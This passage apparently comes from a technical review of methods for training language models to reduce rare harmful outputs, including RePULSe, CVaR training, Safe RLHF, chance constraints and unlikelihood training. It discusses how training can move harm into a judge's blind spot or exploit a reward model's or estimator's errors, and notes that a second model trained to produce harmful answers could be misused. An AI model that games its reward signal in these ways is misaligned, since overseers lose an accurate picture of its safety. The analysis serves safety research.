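| Outcome A | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 0.8% |
| Outcome B | 25 | 10 | 15 | 60% | 1.5% |

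In outcome A, the remaining harm is concentrated in the judge's blind spot, but the amount there has fallen. In outcome B, training has moved more harm into the blind spot. B looks slightly safer than A on the training judge's scores alone. Zhao and colleagues did not use independent judges, so their frontiers can't rule out a result like B.

Still, the printed examples from the larger setting are reassuring, because the trained Llama model refused all four of the harmful requests shown. The examples from the smaller setting are harder to interpret because they stop after 20 tokens. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained model wrote "As a conversational AI, I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but", which might have continued with a refusal or with instructions.

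The reward model can also err in the other direction and give harmless text a very low score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), an analysis of ordinary policy-gradient training, classifies reward errors as benign when they affect outputs that the model is unlikely to produce. RePULSe deliberately looks for unlikely outputs, so it may be more exposed to such errors. With $\beta = 5$, a harmless output that wrongly scores 2 points below a real failure would have more weight in the target than the failure, unless the failure were at least 22,000 times as likely. Many of the second model's samples could then be harmless text that the reward model has scored wrongly. Producing less harmless text that scores below the threshold would also count as an improvement in safety.

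The two-token experiment is less vulnerable to this objection, because a word list defined "bad" and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The two are related, since the classifier presumably rates most of the listed words as toxic, but the improvement was not measured with the training reward itself. However, the experiment used only one prompt.

### How much depends on nearly finished training

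RePULSe spends half its computation on the second model, and that computation could instead be used to train the first model for longer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their result probably depends on how much longer training would help. In the main experiments, going from two passes to four improved the other methods' frontiers only modestly. The researchers had chosen fairly high KL penalties so that training could get close to convergence with limited computation. A training run took about two hours on one GPU in the smaller setting and a little over four hours on four GPUs in the larger one.

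With lower penalties, convergence took longer and the result changed. RePULSe with two passes could still beat the alternatives with two passes, but it was far behind the alternatives with four, so ordinary training was the better choice on an equal computing budget.

Zhao and colleagues expect that RePULSe would outperform the other methods even at low penalties if all of them trained for long enough. They point to the two-token experiment, where it eventually did better with no penalty. This is plausible, and the tabular calculation supports it, since ordinary training pushes less and less against rare failures. But a second model can find the bad two-token continuations of one prompt far more easily than the bad 100-token answers to thousands of prompts. Nobody has run the longer training that would settle the question.

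In the tabular model, doubling the training time only halves a small bad-output probability, so return can be nearly converged while the bad-output rate is still far above its eventual level. This may also be true in the smaller setting, where the KL penalty is weak enough that the optimal model almost never produces bad outputs. In the larger setting, the penalty is stronger, so even the optimal model produces some bad outputs. Standard REINFORCE and PPO aren't designed to reduce the rate below that level, so the reward transformations and the ablation are more informative comparisons there.

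### Larger models and rarer failures

RePULSe can work only if the second model finds bad outputs to learn from. The second model can start as a copy of the model in training, so if that model almost never produces bad outputs, the second model may get little signal. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for well-trained models, whose remaining failures are rarest. Their experiments mostly avoided the problem by using small models, many adversarial prompts and high KL penalties, which kept the outputs varied. They leave better exploration methods and larger-scale tests to future work.

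A steered model like the one Angell and colleagues use to estimate failure rates might be a better starting point, though they did not train a model against its outputs.

A capable second model would also be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, because it is trained to produce harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues reply that anyone able to run reinforcement learning could get a similar model by reversing the sign of the reward, so their method gives attackers little new. They add that the second model generally produces fewer bad outputs as the first model improves, because its target changes with the first model. Developers who use RePULSe still need to secure or delete the second model, since an attacker who obtained it would not have to train one.

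No independent replication or direct follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a related paper, trains on the worst part of the reward distribution but draws all its training outputs from the model being trained, so it doesn't test whether a second model would help.

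## Other training methods aimed at the tail

RePULSe changes where the bad outputs used in training come from. Most other methods keep ordinary sampling and change the objective to give more weight to low rewards, or to high scores on a separate measure of harm, than an average would. Developers can also train against known bad outputs, or try to minimise an estimate of the bad-output probability.

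### Making low rewards count for more

Zhao and colleagues trace reward transformations back to Howard and Matheson's work on risk-sensitive control in 1972. In place of the average reward, Howard and Matheson's approach maximises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta r}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, this measure is almost the average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the lowest rewards dominate. The earlier models A and B had the same average reward, although B produced a terrible output once in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.3$, the measure is 2.000 for A and 1.996 for B. With $\beta = 1$, it is 2.00 for A and 1.41 for B.

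Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with a transformation that subtracts $c\,e^{-\beta r}$ from the reward. This transformation can greatly lower the optimal model's bad-output rate. In the earlier example with a KL coefficient of 2 and an original rate of 1%, setting $c = 3$ and $\beta = 0.3$ reduces the optimal model's rate from 1.1 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in a billion.

The transformation helps much less with getting training to that point. In the tabular model, the wider reward gap raises the average push against a bad output of probability $P$ from about $9P$ to $32P$. The push still shrinks in proportion to $P$, and it acts directly only when a batch contains a bad output.

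The transformation also widens the gaps between the rewards of ordinary outputs. Rewards of 1 and 2 end up 1.58 apart instead of 1, so the model drifts further from the original than the improvement in return justifies. A larger $\beta$ with a smaller $c$ would concentrate the change on the lowest rewards.

Differentiating Howard and Matheson's objective shows how closely it is related to RePULSe:

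$$\nabla_\theta\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[e^{-\beta r}\right]\right) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the target distribution that RePULSe's second model imitates, so RePULSe's second term optimises the 1972 objective on each prompt, up to a constant factor. RePULSe's main contribution is a better way to sample the outputs that dominate this gradient.

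### Training on the worst fraction

Another option is to maximise CVaR, the average reward of the worst outputs. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, start from a standard estimate of its gradient:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\, R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i - \hat{q})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $B$ is the number of outputs in the batch, $R_i$ is the return of output $i$, and $\hat{q}$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$. In practice, they run PPO on the worst outputs in each batch and discard the rest. They begin with whole batches, so that the model also learns from successes, and then gradually reduce the share they keep.

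In one experiment, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −0.44 with this method and −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference is about twice its standard error, based on three training runs per method. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts fixed texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Keeping a smaller fraction raised both perplexity and the average reward over all test prompts, so the method reduced fluency here but not average reward.

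The "tail" in this experiment consists of difficult prompts. Because the method ranks outputs from different prompts together, it may train mostly on ordinary outputs to difficult prompts and rarely on unusually bad outputs to easy ones.

The chosen fractions are also large. Chaudhary and colleagues tried values from 20% to 40%. If a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and each failure scores 9 below the other outputs, the failures lower the average of the worst 20% by only 0.0045. Focusing on the worst 0.01% would make the objective depend only on these failures, but keeping 50 outputs for each update would then require generating 500,000.

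*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a variant that trains a small network to predict the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and fraction. An output with return $R$ then counts as

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta - R,\, 0)$$

With a threshold of 1 and a fraction of 10%, CVaR training counts returns of 2 and 5 both as 1, and a return of 0 as −9. It is therefore also a reward transformation, with a threshold that moves during training. Improving an output that is already above the threshold doesn't increase its transformed reward, so average quality can suffer.

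The paper measures this tradeoff by rerunning Chaudhary and colleagues' method on a model with 70 million parameters. The table gives the average score for the worst 20% of outputs and for the worst 80% (higher is better).

| Task | Worst 20%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 20%, trained on worst 90% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
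| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the tail on every task and lowered the broader average only for film reviews. That 0.10 drop is smaller than its standard error of about 0.16, based on five seeds. The 0.37 gain in the tail is better supported.

The paper's own method trains a single model that takes the fraction as an input. On film reviews, it scored 0.67 for the worst 20% when set to 20%, and 0.90 for the worst 80% when set to 80%. Users can therefore choose a tradeoff without retraining, but each answer uses only one setting. The smallest fraction in training was 10%, so these results don't show how the method affects failures that occur once in thousands of outputs.

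### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harm. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harmfulness, then solves

$$\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le 0$$

along with a limit on the KL divergence. The algorithm maximises $r - \lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ when the average cost is too high and lowering it otherwise. At any moment it is therefore maximising an ordinary average, and rare high costs can be as hard to notice as rare low rewards.

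A stricter rule would keep the cost of every possible output below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so researchers limit the average cost instead.

The relaxation makes very different models look alike. In this made-up example, an output with a cost above 0 is harmful, and one with a cost above 5 is severe.

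| Model | Average cost | Share above 0 | Share above 5 | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: 20% of outputs cost 1, the rest −2 | −1.4 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| F: 5% of outputs cost 10, the rest −2 | −1.4 | 5% | 5% | 10 |
| G: all outputs cost −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| H: 0.05% of outputs cost 10, the rest −2 | −1.994 | 0.05% | 0.05% | −1.4 |

All four models satisfy Safe RLHF's limit. E has many mild violations, F has fewer but severe ones, and G has none, yet all three have the same average. H has the lowest average, although one in 2,000 of its outputs is severely harmful.

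Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the model under a pessimistic constraint, which limits the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation. It then uses held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If this bound is too high, the method returns no model.

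In 30 trials with the allowed failure probability set at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. With no violations in 30 trials, the failure probability is below about 10% at 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the guarantee. GPT-4 also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% and lost 30% on helpfulness, and won 46% and lost 29% on harmlessness, so there was no sign that ordinary quality suffered.

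The guarantee still concerns the average cost. If ordinary outputs have a cost of −2, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would need a cost of about 20,000 to raise the average to zero. The test also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is least plausible when a few extreme costs matter most.

Another problem is that a cost model trained on rankings can give a safe response a positive cost merely because it is slightly worse than another safe response, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out. The paper proposes training on absolute safety labels instead. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so its guarantee depends on a zero point that the rankings don't determine.

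### Limits on how often violations occur

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation directly:

$$\Pr\left(C(x,y) > c\right) \le \alpha$$

This is equivalent to a limit on a quantile. Requiring that at most 1% of outputs have a cost above 5 is the same as requiring that the 99th percentile of cost be at most 5. In the example, F would fail this requirement and H would pass. To reject H, the developer would have to set $\alpha$ below 0.05%.

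Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to protect a model's safety training while it learns a new task. They have a set of harmful prompts and ordinary requests with known safe responses, and measure how much the log-probability of each safe response falls:

$$\Delta_i = \log p_0(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i) - \log p_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

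At most 5% of the examples may have $\Delta_i$ above 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the response's probability. A count of violations has no useful gradient, so the researchers replace each violation with the smooth upper bound $\max(1 + k(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0)$. With their setting of $k = 10$, the rule simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i,\, 0) \le 0.005$$

In practice, then, the method limits another average. But improvements on some examples can no longer offset losses on others, and satisfying the rule on the whole set does guarantee the 5% limit there. The rule can be much stricter than that limit, since a single example with $\Delta_i = 10$ would use up the allowance for 2,000 examples. (An exponential bound would lead back to Howard and Matheson's formula, with $\Delta_i$ in place of negative reward.)

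At each training step, the program checks whether the ordinary update would move the model too quickly towards breaking the rule. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. Estimating the rule from small batches adds noise, so some violations can still occur. The extra calculation also roughly doubles the training time.

In a demanding test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics problems mixed with many harmful examples. They measured its accuracy on new problems and the share of 700 harmful prompts that led to a harmful response. SafeGrad is a competing method that adjusts the gradient when the task conflicts with safety.

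| Model | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the task | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The chance constraint prevented almost all of the increase in harmful responses, but kept only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy. On an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it reduced harmful responses from 54.6% to 34.0%, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%.

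Harmful responses are far from rare when they make up more than a third of all responses. Also, the constraint applies to the probability of fixed safe responses, so a model could satisfy it and still produce new kinds of harmful output. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own outputs instead, which would again make training depend on how often the model produces a bad output.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

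Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim for a stronger condition, called first-order stochastic dominance. If $Q_\theta(u)$ and $Q_0(u)$ are the cost quantiles of the trained and reference models, it requires

$$Q_\theta(u) \le Q_0(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A model that meets this condition is at most as likely as the reference to exceed any given cost, so the developer doesn't need to choose a threshold. But many pairs of models are incomparable, because each is better in a different part of the distribution. The method, RAD, therefore uses a softer rule:

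$$\int_0^1 \max\left(Q_0(u) - Q_\theta(u),\, 0\right) du \ge \kappa$$

This rule counts improvements but ignores deteriorations, so it doesn't guarantee dominance, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the reference model's outputs have a cost of −2 in 99% of cases and 5 in the other 1%, while the new model's have a cost of −3 in 99% of cases and 50 in the other 1%. The integral is 0.99, which would satisfy a requirement of 0.5, even though the cost of the worst 1% of outputs has risen from 5 to 50. The average cost has also fallen, from −1.93 to −2.47.

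RAD can also weight some quantiles more than others. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would make the new model fail this test. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and weights concentrated on the highest costs correspond to CVaR. The researchers report that RAD models were less harmful than Safe RLHF models and about as helpful, including on harmful requests from outside the training distribution. But the program estimates the quantiles from sampled outputs, so failures missing from the sample don't affect them.

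### Pushing down known bad outputs

If a developer already has examples of bad outputs, the sampling problem disappears for those examples. Gradient ascent, named for raising the usual training loss, lowers $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each one. Unlikelihood training instead minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Its push weakens as the unwanted tokens become rare. The push from gradient ascent doesn't, and this has side effects that are easy to see in the tabular model. Suppose there are three good outputs and one bad one, and we take one gradient-ascent step of size 0.1 against the bad output.

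| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good A | 0.6000 | 0.6084 |
| Good B | 0.3000 | 0.2952 |
| Good C | 0.0999 | 0.0964 |
| Bad | 0.000100 | 0.000086 |

The step lowers the probability of the bad output by 14%, but it also makes B and C less likely. Almost all the probability that A gains comes from B and C, because the step raises each good output's logit in proportion to its probability, however rare the bad output is. Repeated steps would push the model towards always producing A. An equivalent unlikelihood step would be 10,000 times smaller, so it would barely affect the good outputs or the bad one.

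In a neural network, the side effects also depend on which outputs share parameters, so the table illustrates only one mechanism. Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't isolate it, because they always combine gradient ascent with ordinary reinforcement learning, which counteracts drops in the probability of good outputs. The mechanism may partly explain why giving RePULSe's second term too much weight lowered the return. Researchers who use gradient ascent for unlearning usually add a similar safeguard, by also training the model to preserve its behaviour on a separate set of examples.

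Zhao and colleagues also tried a gentler update that compares each bad output's reward with the average reward of the model's ordinary outputs. In preliminary tests it did about as well as gradient ascent. It would avoid penalizing a good output that the second model produced by mistake, but RePULSe already gives such outputs little weight.

Another limitation of a fixed list of bad outputs is that lowering their probability may not affect failures outside the list. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected outputs.

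### Minimising an estimated probability

Developers could also train a model to minimise an estimate of its bad-output probability. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalises adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model to behave well on them.

With importance sampling over inputs, only inputs that trigger the bad behaviour contribute to the estimate. Training to reduce the estimate therefore means changing the model's behaviour on the triggering inputs that the search has found, which is essentially adversarial training. This provides no training signal if the search finds no such inputs.

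An estimator that extrapolates from the model's activations could let training reduce the estimated probability of a failure nobody has observed. This matters because training against one search method often gives weak protection against others, as Wu and Hilton note.

Training a model to lower the estimate risks exploiting the estimator's mistakes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, treats two parts of the activations as independent. Training could make that assumption less accurate, which might lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. Wu and Hilton tested their estimators only on fixed models, not as training objectives.

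For sampled outputs, minimising the logarithm of the bad-output probability has a familiar gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{bad}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, \text{bad})}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the average over the model's own bad outputs, which RePULSe's second term approximates when its target is a reward threshold. Using the logarithm keeps the gradient from shrinking as bad outputs become rare. However, halving the rate on a prompt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 then counts the same as halving it from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, although the first prevents 10,000 times as many failures.

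### Which methods share the same axes

Zhao and colleagues report frontiers of return against bad-output rate for RePULSe, REINFORCE, PPO, the exponential reward transformation and the version of RePULSe without a second model. The other methods were evaluated using different measurements, usually on different models.

| Method | Measure of safety | Measure of ordinary quality |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR training (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Reward on the worst prompts | Perplexity and average reward |
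| Risk-conditioned CVaR training | Average score of the worst 20% to 80% of outputs | None separate from the safety score |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost and GPT-4's harmlessness comparisons | Reward and GPT-4's helpfulness comparisons |
| Chance constraint (Entesari and Fazlyab) | Share of harmful responses | Accuracy on the new task |
| RAD | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |

Zhao and colleagues say that Chaudhary and colleagues' method could be seen as a variant of RePULSe without the second model, since both train on the model's own outputs and emphasise the worst. This ablation is therefore the closest available substitute for CVaR training on the shared plot. But it keeps the ordinary reward term and weights outputs exponentially, so its result may not apply to CVaR training.

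The chance-constraint experiments come closest to a plot of return against bad-output rate, because they report a failure rate alongside task performance. But the failure rate comes from a moderation classifier on harmful prompts, and task performance is accuracy on a new task, which doesn't include a KL penalty. None of these comparisons includes unlikelihood training or minimising an extrapolated probability.
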